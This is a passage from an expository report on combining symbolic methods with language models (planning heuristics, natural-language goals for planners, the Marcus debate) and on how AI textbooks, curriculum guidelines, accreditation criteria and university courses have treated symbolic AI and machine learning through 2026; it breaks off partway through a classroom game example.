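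OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) changes nothing for practical solvers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm begins to do better than trying every combination at 2^131,071 variables or clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. He also compared the Lean statement with the intended theorem and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. Solvers based on clause learning are fast because they exploit structure in real problems, and the hypothesis is only about the worst case.

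The consequences are theoretical. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume the hypothesis, so they no longer establish their conclusions, though those conclusions may still be true. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

### Language models as helpers for planners

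In planning, a language model can write the heuristic that a planner uses to guide its search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a model the PDDL description of a domain, two example tasks and some sample code, and asked for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. They generated 25 functions for each domain, tested them on training tasks and kept the best. The planner used that function in a greedy search, which always explores the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal.

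For Blocksworld, DeepSeek R1 wrote a function that estimates how many actions are left. It adds 1 for each block in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. If block A is in the wrong place and has two blocks on top of it, it adds 5. Clearing and moving A takes six actions, since picking up and putting down count separately, so the estimate is quite good.

The function for Spanner fixes the fault that misleads ordinary planners by assigning each nut its own spanner and adding a large penalty if there are too few spanners. The search solved 70 of 90 Spanner tasks with this function, while each traditional heuristic in the comparison solved 30.

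| Source of the estimates | Planner's language | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind search) | Python | 120 |
| FF, a standard general heuristic | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six general heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Statistical learning from training tasks | C++ | 371 |
| Functions written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The result is impressive because Python is much slower than C++, and the functions cost only about 77 cents per domain. They did worse in Floortile, where they solved 4 tasks, against 10 for FF in the same planner. A bad function can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies the actions. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system for problems with numerical quantities.

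A language model can also help by turning a plain request into a formal goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this for a company that uses planners to test video games. A request for player 1 to have built a pulse tank and hold at least 1,000 resources becomes:

```
(:goal (and (made p1 pulse_tank_type)
            (<= 1000 (resources p1))))
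```

Employees wrote 90 goals, half of which the planner's vocabulary couldn't express. The six models, all from 2025, handled 92–96% correctly. Their most common mistake was to write a formal goal for a request that the vocabulary couldn't express. That is worse than a syntax error, because the planner would find a valid plan for something the tester didn't ask for. A human expert did the harder job of describing the game's actions.

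### Kautz's classification

In a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted combinations like these into six types. Most of the examples below come from the systems above.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes symbols in and gives symbols out | a translation network |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, Stockfish |
| A network produces symbols and passes them to a reasoner | requests translated into goals for a planner |
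| A network trains on examples made by a symbolic program | AlphaGeometry's language model |
| Symbolic structure shapes the network itself | networks built on Smolensky's tensor products |
| A network uses a symbolic reasoner inside its own thinking | roughly, a language model that calls Lean as it works |

The types overlap, since AlphaGeometry's engine also calls the model that it helped to train. The planning heuristics don't fit any of the types well, because the language model writes them as ordinary, readable programs before the search begins and isn't used during the search.

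### Who deserves the credit

Gary Marcus has argued for years that hybrid systems support the case for symbolic AI. He said this of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry in 2024, and of language models that write and run Python code in 2025. He reasons that neural networks are unreliable at exact operations on variables, that companies got better results by adding tools that perform those operations, and that critics were therefore wrong to dismiss symbolic AI.

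Others reply that the tools are ordinary software, and that a learned model decides when to use them and what to enter. An accountant who uses a calculator doesn't show that the brain works like one. The dispute is partly about definitions. If running any program counts as symbolic AI, Marcus is right, but his claim is a weak one.

Researchers can test the rest by removing one part of a system and measuring how well it performs without it. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating enormously, from 3,055 to 5,185. But even without search, its network was almost as strong as the complete AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144), so better training can replace a good deal of search.

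In 2024 DeepMind also trained a network that plays strong blitz chess without search. However, it learned from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had scored using search.

The evidence from mathematics is just as mixed. AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of the 30 problems without the language model, while GPT-4 alone solved none. Later in 2024, other researchers combined the engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 without any learned model. Yet in 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary English rather than Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used no tools to achieve the planning scores that Corrêa and colleagues reported.

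Marcus is right that search and exact checking have added a lot. The results give less support to the older symbolic idea that people should write down what they know about a subject, since Stockfish improved when a network replaced its hand-written chess knowledge.

A fairer test would run the same model with and without its tool, using the same amount of computation, and repeat this with larger problems and newer models. If Marcus is right, the tool's advantage should persist as models improve and increase as problems get larger, whereas it should shrink if the tools are mainly a convenience. Researchers could also replace Lean with a learned judge of proofs and count how many false proofs it accepts.

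Nobody has published such a comparison for the 2026 proofs. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. Anthropic's statement about its 3-SAT algorithm gives the number of tokens, but not whether the model used Lean while looking for the idea or only to check it afterwards.

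## What AI courses and degrees have required, 1977–2026

No single course can cover all the methods described so far. Textbooks, curriculum guidelines and degree requirements show which ones teachers have prioritized and how that has changed.

### Textbooks

Patrick Winston of MIT published one of the first widely used textbooks, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1977. Much of it taught readers to program in LISP. It also covered learning, using a program from Winston's doctoral research that learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. The teacher first described an arch, in which two upright blocks supported a third, and then a "near miss" in which the uprights touched. That was the only difference, so the program added "the uprights must not touch" to its definition. Like Graham's spam filter, the program learned from examples, but it needed only a few well-chosen ones and produced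 a readable description instead of a set of weights.

Nils Nilsson had once worked on neural networks, but his *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) has no chapter on learning. The table sorts the chapters of that book, the last edition of Winston's, and all four editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which became the standard textbook. "Other" includes introductions, language, vision, robotics and philosophy.

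| Textbook | Search and constraints | Logic, representation and planning | Probability and decisions | Learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 1980 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Winston, third edition, 1992 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| Russell and Norvig, 2003 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| Russell and Norvig, 2010 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
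| Russell and Norvig, 2020 (US edition) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

A third of the chapters in Winston's 1992 edition are about learning, which doesn't fit the idea that textbooks ignored learning until statistics took over. Three of those chapters cover neural networks, and most of the others cover methods that produce results a person can read, such as decision trees. The book has no chapter on probability, a subject to which Russell and Norvig gave four chapters in 1995.

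In Russell and Norvig's book, search and logic together fell from 11 chapters to 9 between 1995 and 2020, while probability and learning rose from 8 to 11. Planning shrank the most, from three chapters to one. The number of chapters on learning never changed, but their contents did. In 1995 neural networks shared a chapter with Bayesian networks. By 2020 deep learning had its own chapter and another in the part on language, and the chapter on using logical knowledge in learning was gone.

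Chapter counts are a crude measure, since chapters vary in length and lecturers skip many of them. Curriculum guidelines give hours, which are easier to compare.

### The hours in the joint guidelines

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has published guidelines for undergraduate computer science degrees since 1968. The IEEE Computer Society joined in 1991, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined for the latest edition, CS2023. Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, compare the AI hours in CS2023 with those in the 2013 edition. Both served on the committee that wrote the AI part of CS2023, as did Norvig. The table adds the hours from the 2001 edition.

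| Topic | 2001: every student | 2013: second tier | 2023: every student | 2023: extra for AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | elective | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and societal impact | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **16** | **18** |

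For non-specialists, the hours for representation fell from 4 to 3 to 2, while those for machine learning rose from none to 2 to 4. The hours for search hardly changed. In 2023, search still had more hours than machine learning for non-specialists and the same number for specialists.

The 2013 edition divided its core hours, the minimum classroom time for each subject, into two tiers. According to ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model*, universities were to cover all of the first tier (165 hours) and at least 80% of the topics in the second (143 hours). All ten AI hours were in the second tier. The remaining 20% comes to almost 29 hours, so a university could drop AI and still follow the guidelines. The 80% applied to topics, though Eaton and Epstein describe the second tier as required of about 80% of computer science students.

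The 2013 guidelines did not require every student to study AI, but "from zero to 16 hours" overstates the change. A university that trimmed the second tier evenly would have taught about eight hours of AI, and the 2001 guidelines had required ten for every student. The increase is still notable because the core as a whole shrank from 308 hours in 2013 to 270.

### Why the total is both 16 and 12

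Eaton and Epstein worked from a near-final draft and warned that the published version might differ. The final text, in ACM's *Computer Science* (2025), lists the same hours for each topic but gives the total for every student as 12 instead of 16.

The difference comes from four hours that AI shares with other subjects. The guidelines count three hours of *uninformed search*, which explores a problem without any estimate of the distance to the goal, under algorithms, and one hour of basic probability under mathematics. A student learns 16 hours of AI material, but AI contributes only 12 to the 270-hour total for all 17 subjects because the shared hours are already counted elsewhere.

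This difference in counting can change the conclusion. In the 16-hour version, search leads machine learning by 5 hours to 4. In the 12-hour version, search has only 2 hours of its own, and machine learning has 4. The 16-hour version is better for describing what students learn, while the 12-hour version shows what a department has to add if its algorithms and mathematics courses already cover the shared topics.

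### What happened to logic

The subject matter taught under knowledge representation has changed more than the hours assigned to it. In 2013 its three hours included a review of logic, the resolution rule, Bayes' theorem, and forward and backward chaining, which XCON and MYCIN used.

In 2023 every student is supposed to learn about types of representation, basic probability and Bayesian inference. Logic is one of the types of representation, alongside learned representations and networks of probabilities. A suggested exercise is to translate a problem from English into logical form. Of the two hours meant for every student, one is the shared hour on probability, and logic takes up part of the other. Specialists spend two extra hours on probability distributions, independence, Markov models and decision making.

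Resolution and chaining have moved to an elective unit on logic, along with description logics, expert systems, semantic networks and the logic programming language Prolog. Planning is a separate elective unit, where students can write a problem in PDDL and run a planner on it. The history of AI is also optional, so a student can meet every requirement without learning that AI had two traditions.

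ACM's text calls these changes "a slight reduction on symbolic methods". That is fair for search, which remains prominent, but it understates the reduction in logic. But the committee didn't single out symbolic topics, since language processing, robotics, vision and the detailed treatment of Bayesian networks are also in elective units. The guidelines also list first-order logic and logical proofs among the mathematics that students of AI need. Many students will therefore still learn to use logic to write proofs, but not how programs can reason with it.

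The guidelines also suggest how to divide a typical AI course:

| Topic | Hours |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 12 |
| Search | 9 |
| Probability | 5 |
| Introduction | 4 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 4 |
| Applications and societal impact (spread through the course) | 4 |
| Logic unit | 0 |
| Planning unit | 0 |

The suggested second course is machine learning, which has 32 hours on that subject and none on the search unit. A university that wanted to teach both traditions could instead use the second course for the logic and planning units.

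The figures are minimums, which the committee kept low so that small colleges could meet them. The committee also received complaints from reviewers on both sides. The next edition may raise the core hours for AI, since ACM has agreed to consider a suggestion to do so.

### What American AI majors required in 2026

Curriculum guidelines are only recommendations. Eaton and Epstein say these heavily influence degrees around the world, but Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, found no record of a university applying them in full. They also surveyed what universities have done.

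The researchers used search tools and a language model to collect degree requirements from the websites of 569 American institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. About a third of the links the tools first found were wrong, so people checked and corrected them. In April 2026 the researchers found 73 majors in AI, up from 62 at the end of January. Complete requirements were public for 66 of the 73.

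Of the 66 majors, 92% required a general AI course and 77% required a machine learning course. Every major that didn't require general AI did require machine learning. With the published figure of 46 majors that required both, this is enough to work out how all 66 divide up:

| Required courses | Majors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning | 46 | 69.7% |
| General AI, but no separate machine learning course | 15 | 22.7% |
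| Machine learning, but no general AI course | 5 | 7.6% |

Only five majors let a student graduate with a machine learning course but no general AI course, so universities have not simply replaced "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning", at least in course names. Deep learning, ethics and language processing were the next most common requirements, each required by slightly more than a third of the majors.

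On average, a major required specific AI courses worth about 18 of the degree's 120 credits, but the requirement ranged from 3 to 42 credits. Some of the majors near the low end of that range leave most of the AI to electives, and others concentrate on data science.

Minors are much narrower. Of the 87 that the researchers analysed, 78.2% required a general AI course, but none required both general AI and machine learning. Fifty-nine had only one compulsory course, so the content of that course matters a great deal for students taking those minors.

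### What a course title hides

Muzny and colleagues sorted courses by type and did not analyse what each one taught. Their "general AI" category consists of introductions for beginners, the traditional course for third- and fourth-year students, and courses that combine AI with machine learning. A course in any of these groups could spend anywhere from one week to ten on search and logic.

Course titles sometimes show whether a degree covers both traditions. Portland State University's *Artificial Intelligence BS* lists "Classical Artificial Intelligence" in the third year and "Machine Learning" in the fourth, so its students evidently take a course in each. The title of Seward County Community College's *CS1323*, "Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals", is much less informative. The course description lists history, search, knowledge representation, language processing, machine learning and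 practical work with OpenAI's programming interface, all in three credits with no prerequisites. It doesn't show how much time the course spends on knowledge representation.

The course suggested in the guidelines is another example. Its title is "Artificial Intelligence", so a survey like this one would count it as general AI, although it has no hours from the logic or planning units.

The 92% is therefore a rough upper limit. It is the share of majors with a compulsory course that would normally cover search and logic, but some of those courses may not teach them. It is hard to learn more from the survey because it has separate categories for deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics and vision, but none for logic, planning or knowledge representation. A compulsory course in one of those would probably be listed under "miscellaneous". Finding out how much symbolic AI students learn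 would require syllabuses, and preferably assignments and exams too, since a course might only mention A* in a lecture or might have students spend much longer implementing it.

### Symbolic AI as a foundation

In July 2026 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, published a list of what any AI programme should include. CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) names eight foundations:

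- mathematics
- core computer science
- symbolic AI and optimization
- machine learning
- human-centred AI and ethics
- generative AI
- AI applications and systems
- professional skills

The third item covers representation, reasoning, search, heuristics, planning and constraint satisfaction. This makes planning a foundation, whereas CS2023 treats it as an elective. Robotics and computer vision are only supplementary. This is probably the clearest recent statement that symbolic methods belong in every AI programme, and it uses the name "symbolic AI", which few course titles do.

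The list doesn't settle how much time they should get, since it gives no hours and allows a university to teach a foundation as a full course or as a module inside another one. Learned models also take up two of the eight items, machine learning and generative AI. The list came from two workshops with 29 participants, each from a different institution, following roundtables in 2025. It is a small group's considered view of what programmes should contain and doesn't describe what they currently teach.

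### The proposed accreditation criteria

Accreditation has more force than a recommendation. ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, sends outside reviewers to check whether a degree meets published criteria. Until recently it had no criteria specifically for AI. According to its *Proposed Changes*, ABET released draft criteria for comment on 24 October 2025, for programmes with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or something similar in their titles.

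The text is in *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes*, from CSAB, the body that develops ABET's computing criteria. A programme would need at least 42 semester credits of AI and computing, including "AI foundations, such as reasoning, heuristic search, and knowledge representation". The same list has separate items for machine learning (including deep learning), data and knowledge engineering, system design and ethics. A degree called "Machine Learning" would have to meet the same criteria, so it couldn't teach only machine learning.

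Because the criteria say "such as", however, a university might argue that it covers the foundations of AI with reasoning and search but very little knowledge representation. The criteria also list topics without prescribing courses or a minimum time for each. The mathematics requirement is more one-sided. It calls for at least nine credits, including statistical inference, linear algebra, probability and optimization, and doesn't mention logic or discrete mathematics.

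The total number of credits should not be a problem for most existing majors. In the survey by Muzny and colleagues, the average major had 47.3 credits in computer science and AI: 18.1 of required AI, 9.9 of AI electives and 19.3 of other required computer science. But majors vary widely, and some would have to add courses.

ABET's computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026. The last step was a vote on 6 November by another ABET body, the Computing Area Delegation. CSAB (2026) expected the delegation to approve them, but the published text still describes them as pending, so approval is likely but unconfirmed. Even if approved, they don't take effect until autumn 2027, so no degree had to meet them in 2026.

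The proposed changes to the criteria for ordinary computer science degrees list algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development as fundamental topics, but not AI. The changes proposed for all computing degrees mention AI only as a tool that students should learn to use responsibly. A computer science degree could therefore meet these requirements without teaching search or machine learning as a branch of AI.

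### Evidence from outside the United States

Much less information is available about other countries, and most of it concerns how many AI courses there are, not what they teach. Muzny and colleagues summarise three studies:

| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| He, Pang and Lam, 2024 | AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities | 21–41% of the compulsory courses were AI courses |
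| Niousha, 2024 | a random sample of 80 research universities in the United States and Canada | universities most often had three AI courses, with more variation in Canada |
| Xia, Li and Cheng, 2026 | AI courses worldwide | course topics matched the CS2023 guidelines well |

The third study comes closest to comparing content across countries, but it relied on word counts and on grouping courses with similar names, so it has the same weakness as a survey of titles. For example, the word count would be the same whether "representation" in a course description referred to logical formulas or to the vectors inside a neural network.

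The American guidelines are influential abroad. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from workshops that the National University of Singapore and Google ran in Singapore, calls CS2023 the current standard for undergraduate computer science. The faculty workshop had 30 participants from Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania.

The white paper also discusses symbolic methods that surveys of AI courses miss completely, because students learn them in other computer science courses. *Formal verification*, Lean's original purpose, uses logic to prove that a program does what its specification says. *Type systems* apply the same idea in a more limited way, letting a computer reject certain mistakes, such as adding a number to a name, before the program runs. The white paper argues that both become more important as AI writes more code,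 but notes that universities have usually treated them as advanced or elective topics.

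## Arguments for and against teaching the two together

The CS2023 AI committee published the objections it received and its answers to them, which together are a good record of what teachers disagree about. Many of the objections are about ethics or wording, but several are about how much room symbolic methods should have in the curriculum. A good reason to include both symbolic methods and machine learning in a degree, however, may not be a reason to teach them together in one course.

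### Class time and jobs

In October 2023 the committee sent a near-final draft to the mailing lists of AAAI and its education community. One reviewer, who had been a professor for a decade and had worked on AI in companies for five years, called the draft "very archaic" in a reply printed in ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report*. The reviewer wrote that nearly everything is now deep learning and that a student who followed the draft could get neither an AI job nor a place on a PhD programme. They also wanted more statistics and experimental design, because deep learning is so empirical, and more on running models in production.

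The committee answered that the required hours are a minimum and already include deep learning, and that students who want a career in AI should also take electives. This is reasonable, though the committee thereby concedes that the core alone won't get anyone a job in AI. The reviewer gave no hiring figures, and was less hostile to the older methods than "archaic" suggests, since he or she also recommended offering one course on them. Other readers complained that the draft gave classical AI too little attention. Eaton and Epstein admit that the final curriculum is "one-size-fits-none".

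A course that covers both kinds of material can run out of time. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a ten-week introduction to AI for 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell. Pisan kept the classical topics, such as search and game playing, and also planned to have students build a language model from scratch. When time ran short, team projects took over the weeks set aside for the language model, leaving only an optional reading. Several students wrote that the language model was the part they had most wanted. This is only one course, but it lost most of its modern half, as the "archaic" reviewer would have feared.

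Teachers are also scarce. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey answered by 56 large computing departments, 95% of which named a lack of people to teach AI as the top obstacle to offering more of it. A joint course needs one teacher who is comfortable with both traditions, or two who can plan it together.

### Whether search belongs in an AI course

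ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* includes a comment from a reviewer of an earlier draft who wanted to remove search from the AI curriculum. The reviewer argued that all of computer science uses search algorithms, so an AI course should take them for granted, as it does programming and mathematics. The report also includes a suggested syllabus with 18 units for seven subjects. Machine learning and deep learning get four units each, symbolic representation and reasoning gets two, and search isn't listed.

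The committee replied that many modern AI methods are based on search, and that it had already counted the hours on uninformed search under algorithms. Eaton and Epstein add that students can think of training a model as a search for good weights. That comparison is somewhat loose, because backpropagation keeps no list of alternatives and never backtracks. AlphaGo is a better example, because it runs a tree search to choose each move.

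One of Pisan's students made the same point as the reviewer, complaining that the course had "degraded to a 342-343 algorithms class". (343 is the university's data-structures course.) The objection is good where students have already learned to explore a graph without a heuristic. It is weaker for A*, minimax and constraint solving, which an algorithms course may not cover. A teacher could sensibly drop the repeated material and spend the time on those topics.

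### How constraint satisfaction got in

Some of the most successful objections came from people who wanted more symbolic AI. The October draft made an elective of constraint satisfaction, the method used in the scheduling example with two jobs and one machine. Yet the core for AI specialists included beam search, which saves time by keeping only a few of the best partial solutions at each step.

Several people protested. One pointed out that constraint satisfaction had been AI's main source of industrial applications from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, in tasks such as drawing up nurses' rotas and configuring products. Another counted the titles of published papers:

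| Where | "Constraint satisfaction" in the title | "Beam search" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence* (journal) | 53 | 1 |
| *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (journal) | 12 | 1 |
| Everything on ScienceDirect, a publisher's database | 310 | 71 |

The same person noted that Sudoku and university timetables make the idea easy to introduce. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers often leave a method out of a paper's title when they are using it rather than studying it. Translation networks relied on beam search for years, for example, but the papers' titles didn't mention it.

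The committee agreed anyway, moving constraint satisfaction into the specialist core and raising the specialists' hours for search from four to six. In the same round it added an hour for every student, and another for specialists, to cover generative models and ethics. The committee could give something to both camps by adding hours, an option that a lecturer with ten weeks doesn't have.

### Old methods without a use

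Students may learn A* on a toy map and expert systems as history, and never need either again. A reviewer of the earlier draft made a similar point about search, noting that AI courses had taught it for longer than anything else. The reviewer said teachers should be more selective and start from the search that people now use every day, rather than from games. The committee left this to instructors, replying that they were free to do so and could teach minimax with examples from economics.

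There is some evidence that students don't get to use these methods properly. Langley (2019), in *An Integrative Framework for Artificial Intelligence Education*, looked at the websites of introductory courses at ten major American universities. In many exercises, students ran a ready-made package or added a few lines to someone else's program. They learned about logic and Bayesian networks but had little practice expressing knowledge in them. Langley rated the courses on five criteria, including breadth and programming, and no course got a top mark on any of them. He admits that the ratings are subjective and that many teachers would disagree with the criteria. His complaint is also about how universities teach symbolic AI, so better exercises could address it.

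The simplest reply is that some of these methods are still in daily use, since planners and solvers can guarantee results that language models can't. Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that even if machines stopped needing symbols, people would still need them to state what an AI system must do and to check that it has done it. Sun compares this to a junction where every car drives itself and tracks all the others. The cars no longer need a traffic light, but a pedestrian still does, because nobody can inspect what the cars have calculated.

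Sun supports this with examples but no data, and he may be too quick to dismiss symbolic methods as tools for machines, given how often language models now write search programs or call solvers. If he is right, though, students should spend less time building a theorem prover and more time writing specifications and working out whether a formal statement means what its author intended. CS2023 leaves most of that material to electives.

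Pisan offers a third answer, that graduates should be "pilots, not competitors to the autopilot". He argues that a student who has built a search program by hand can tell when an AI tool's version has gone wrong. This is plausible, but he hasn't tested it.

### Hybrids, and what the name "AI" promises

Eaton and Epstein argue for keeping symbolic methods in the curriculum because these methods have unique capabilities, are in common use, broaden a student's education, and make systems easier to interpret. They also expect neurosymbolic systems to become more important. These are all reasons to teach symbolic AI somewhere in a degree.

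Hybrid systems are another reason to teach symbolic AI alongside machine learning, because some of their worst mistakes happen where the symbolic and learned parts meet. For example, a language model can write a formal goal for a request that the planner's vocabulary can't express. To anticipate this mistake, a student has to know both that language models make it and what the planner can express. Students need the same mix of knowledge when a model mistranslates a theorem into Lean and the system proves the wrong statement. A department could still teach this through two separate courses followed by a project that needs both.

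Some people also argue that a degree in AI should cover more than machine learning. ACM's *AI Version Gamma* (2023) describes AI as traditionally a mix of symbolic and "subsymbolic" approaches, and says students should learn when an AI approach suits a problem. A participant in the discussions that Cowit and colleagues organised promised to "fight till the end" for symbolic AI and added, "This is not going to be a degree in machine learning."

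The argument that an AI degree should match its title is sound, because a student who enrols in one can fairly expect to learn about search and logic. But a university could also fix a mismatch by changing the title, so the argument can't show that symbolic AI is worth learning.

### The 2025 roundtables

That remark comes from the largest recent consultation on the subject. In 2025 the Computing Research Association held 32 online roundtables with 202 experts from 130 colleges and universities and 12 companies and non-profits. For any kind of AI education, the experts recommended a brief history of all forms of AI, introductions to symbolic and statistical AI, an overview of applications, and the usual core of programming, data structures and algorithms. For a dedicated AI degree, they wanted deeper treatment of search, planning, logic and knowledge representation, as well as deep learning.

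This support is narrower than it looks, because only 64 of the 202 roundtable participants were in the groups that discussed what to teach. Six of those 64 came from industry, and none of those groups was for community colleges. The other three themes were equipment and staff, making room for more students, and attracting students from all backgrounds.

The organisers also used purposive sampling, which means they deliberately looked for people with AI expertise or a part in running AI courses, from many types of institution. This is a good way to collect a range of experience, but the results can't show what share of all AI teachers would agree. People who already teach a broad AI course are also likely to think it's a good idea.

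The organisers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the discussions, which produced 10,000 to 15,000 words of transcript per 75-minute session. They gave it the transcripts and notes, told it to use nothing else, and asked for the main themes, the disagreements and supporting quotations. To check the summaries, two people read randomly chosen one-minute segments of the transcripts, listed the themes they found and looked for them in Gemini's summaries. A third person read every transcript.

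That procedure is fairly careful, but Cowit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out invented material. The checks were better at finding points Gemini had missed than points it had made up, because they began with the transcript and looked for matches in the summary. The published account also mostly uses phrases such as "many experts", so a reader can't tell whether ten people or sixty wanted more symbolic AI. The account is still good evidence that experienced teachers hold this view and of the reasons they give.

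### Fashions that reverse

Kenneth Church argues for teaching both sides, regardless of which is better today. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, he suggests that research on language swings every twenty years or so between *empiricism*, which starts from data, and *rationalism*, which starts from explicit theories of how language works. Empiricism was in fashion in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s. On this view, students should learn the arguments of whichever side is currently out of fashion, because they may need them later.

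Church checked three standard textbooks and found that students were unlikely to hear those arguments. None of the three mentioned John Pierce, the critic of machine translation and speech recognition. Only one mentioned Minsky and Papert's objections to the perceptron. Another recommended their book as a description of the perceptron algorithm, which could leave a student thinking that Minsky and Papert favored perceptrons.

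He also gives an example of a problem this ignorance might cause. The telephone company AT&T had a collection of comments, some of which people had labelled as good or bad for the company. Expressions like "Mickey Mouse" and "rinky-dink" were hardly ever neutral, but they were bad for AT&T when they described AT&T and good for it when they described a competitor. A weighted sum of words has to give "Mickey Mouse" a single weight, so it can't get both cases right. This is the exclusive-or problem, which still affected popular methods more than forty years after researchers first described it. Somebody who knew the old argument would know to add word pairs or hidden units.

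Church had tentatively forecast a return to rationalism in the 2010s, but neural networks took over instead. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, call this a third wave of empiricism and regret the pendulum metaphor, since several approaches usually coexist. They still repeat the advice, and report that courses were dropping older topics to make room for newer methods.

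The forecast failed, but the advice still holds because it only requires that the future be hard to predict. Neural networks are the best example, since a student in 1975 who learned only the winning side's view of them would have been badly prepared for 1986, let alone 2012. But uncertainty is a reason to teach many subjects, including statistics, linguistics and psychology, and it doesn't determine how many weeks to spend on logic. Church doubted that textbooks could cover everything and suggested sending students to other departments.

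### Ways to organise the course

Most introductory courses go topic by topic. *Teaching AI Interactively* (Reddig, Crutcher and Moon, 2026) describes one at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose four topics are search, reasoning with uncertainty, probabilistic reasoning over time, and machine learning. This structure is easy to timetable, and a lecturer can replace one topic without changing the others. Langley objects that students come away thinking of AI as a collection of unrelated algorithms. A course like this can cover both traditions without requiring students to compare them.

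A historical course would have to compare the two approaches. Church doesn't outline one, but his examples suggest how it could work. Students might train a single perceptron unit, watch it fail at exclusive-or, read Minsky and Papert's criticism and then add a hidden layer. But the history could take up time students need for current methods. A single lecture can cover some of the comparison. Northwestern University's lecture *Large Language Models vs Symbolic AI* lists the strengths and weaknesses of each side and suggests that whether we still need symbolic AI depends on whether the goal was to build intelligent machines or to understand human thought.

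Langley proposes that students build a whole agent. They first write a program that matches patterns, such as the conditions for a legal move in a puzzle, and then add a way of choosing between the matches. Next they build a reasoner, a controller that acts in a simulated world, and a planner, each of which reuses the earlier code. In the last weeks they combine everything into, say, a simulated robot that has to change its plan when objects move unexpectedly. Langley taught a similar graduate course in the late 1980s and considers it a success, but gives no results.

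This is the best design for showing how the parts of a symbolic system fit together, but it isn't a joint course. Langley leaves machine learning to a later course, arguing that students can't understand how a program improves at a task until they understand how it performs the task. That is true of some learning methods, but Graham's spam filter takes very little preparation to understand. Langley also cites AlphaGo as a reason to teach integrated systems, yet a student who took only his course would not have studied the part of AlphaGo that learns.

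*Bridging Traditional Machine Learning and Large Language Models* (Li, 2025) describes a course at Oklahoma Christian University that joins two kinds of statistical learning. Students spend seven weeks on methods such as logistic regression and small neural networks, and seven on language models. The course has no unit on search or logic. Students had trouble connecting the two halves by themselves, so Li set similar problems to solve with both approaches and asked students to match up the concepts. Students would probably need even more help to connect machine learning with logic.

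Pisan's course keeps the classical content but changes the rules on AI use and grading. In 2023 his syllabus didn't mention AI tools, and exams counted for 40% of the grade. In 2026 he required students to use AI and dropped the exams, but students still had to write their reflections in their own words. In one assignment, they had to decode a sentence in Morse code with no gaps between the letters. They couldn't write any code themselves, so they had to instruct an AI to write the program and hand in a log of their prompts. They also had to explain where their own intuition had narrowed the search and where it had led the AI into a dead end. This is a good way to teach search in 2026, because students have to understand the problem well enough to direct the AI's solution.

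The students weren't fully convinced. When Pisan asked them to design a fair grading policy for a course like his, most groups brought back some kind of supervised test. The median overall rating was 3.8, compared with 3.9 for his 2023 course, and an index of challenge and engagement fell from 5.1 to 4.2. Pisan points out that these numbers can't show what caused the drop, because the students were different and so much had changed.

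### One week, one game, two methods

The two can be taught together without creating a new degree. The Georgia Tech course has a game called Grid Knockout that would suit a week of three classes. The board is a square grid of numbers. One player, Max, removes the top or bottom half, then the other, Min, removes the left or right half, and they continue until one number is left. Max wants that number to be high, and Min wants it to be low.

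In the first class, students play on paper with a 4 × 4 grid and then write a minimax program, as they do at Georgia Tech. The rest of this plan is only a suggestion. Here is the smallest possible game:

| Row | Numbers | Total | What Max gets by keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4, 5 | 9 | 4 |

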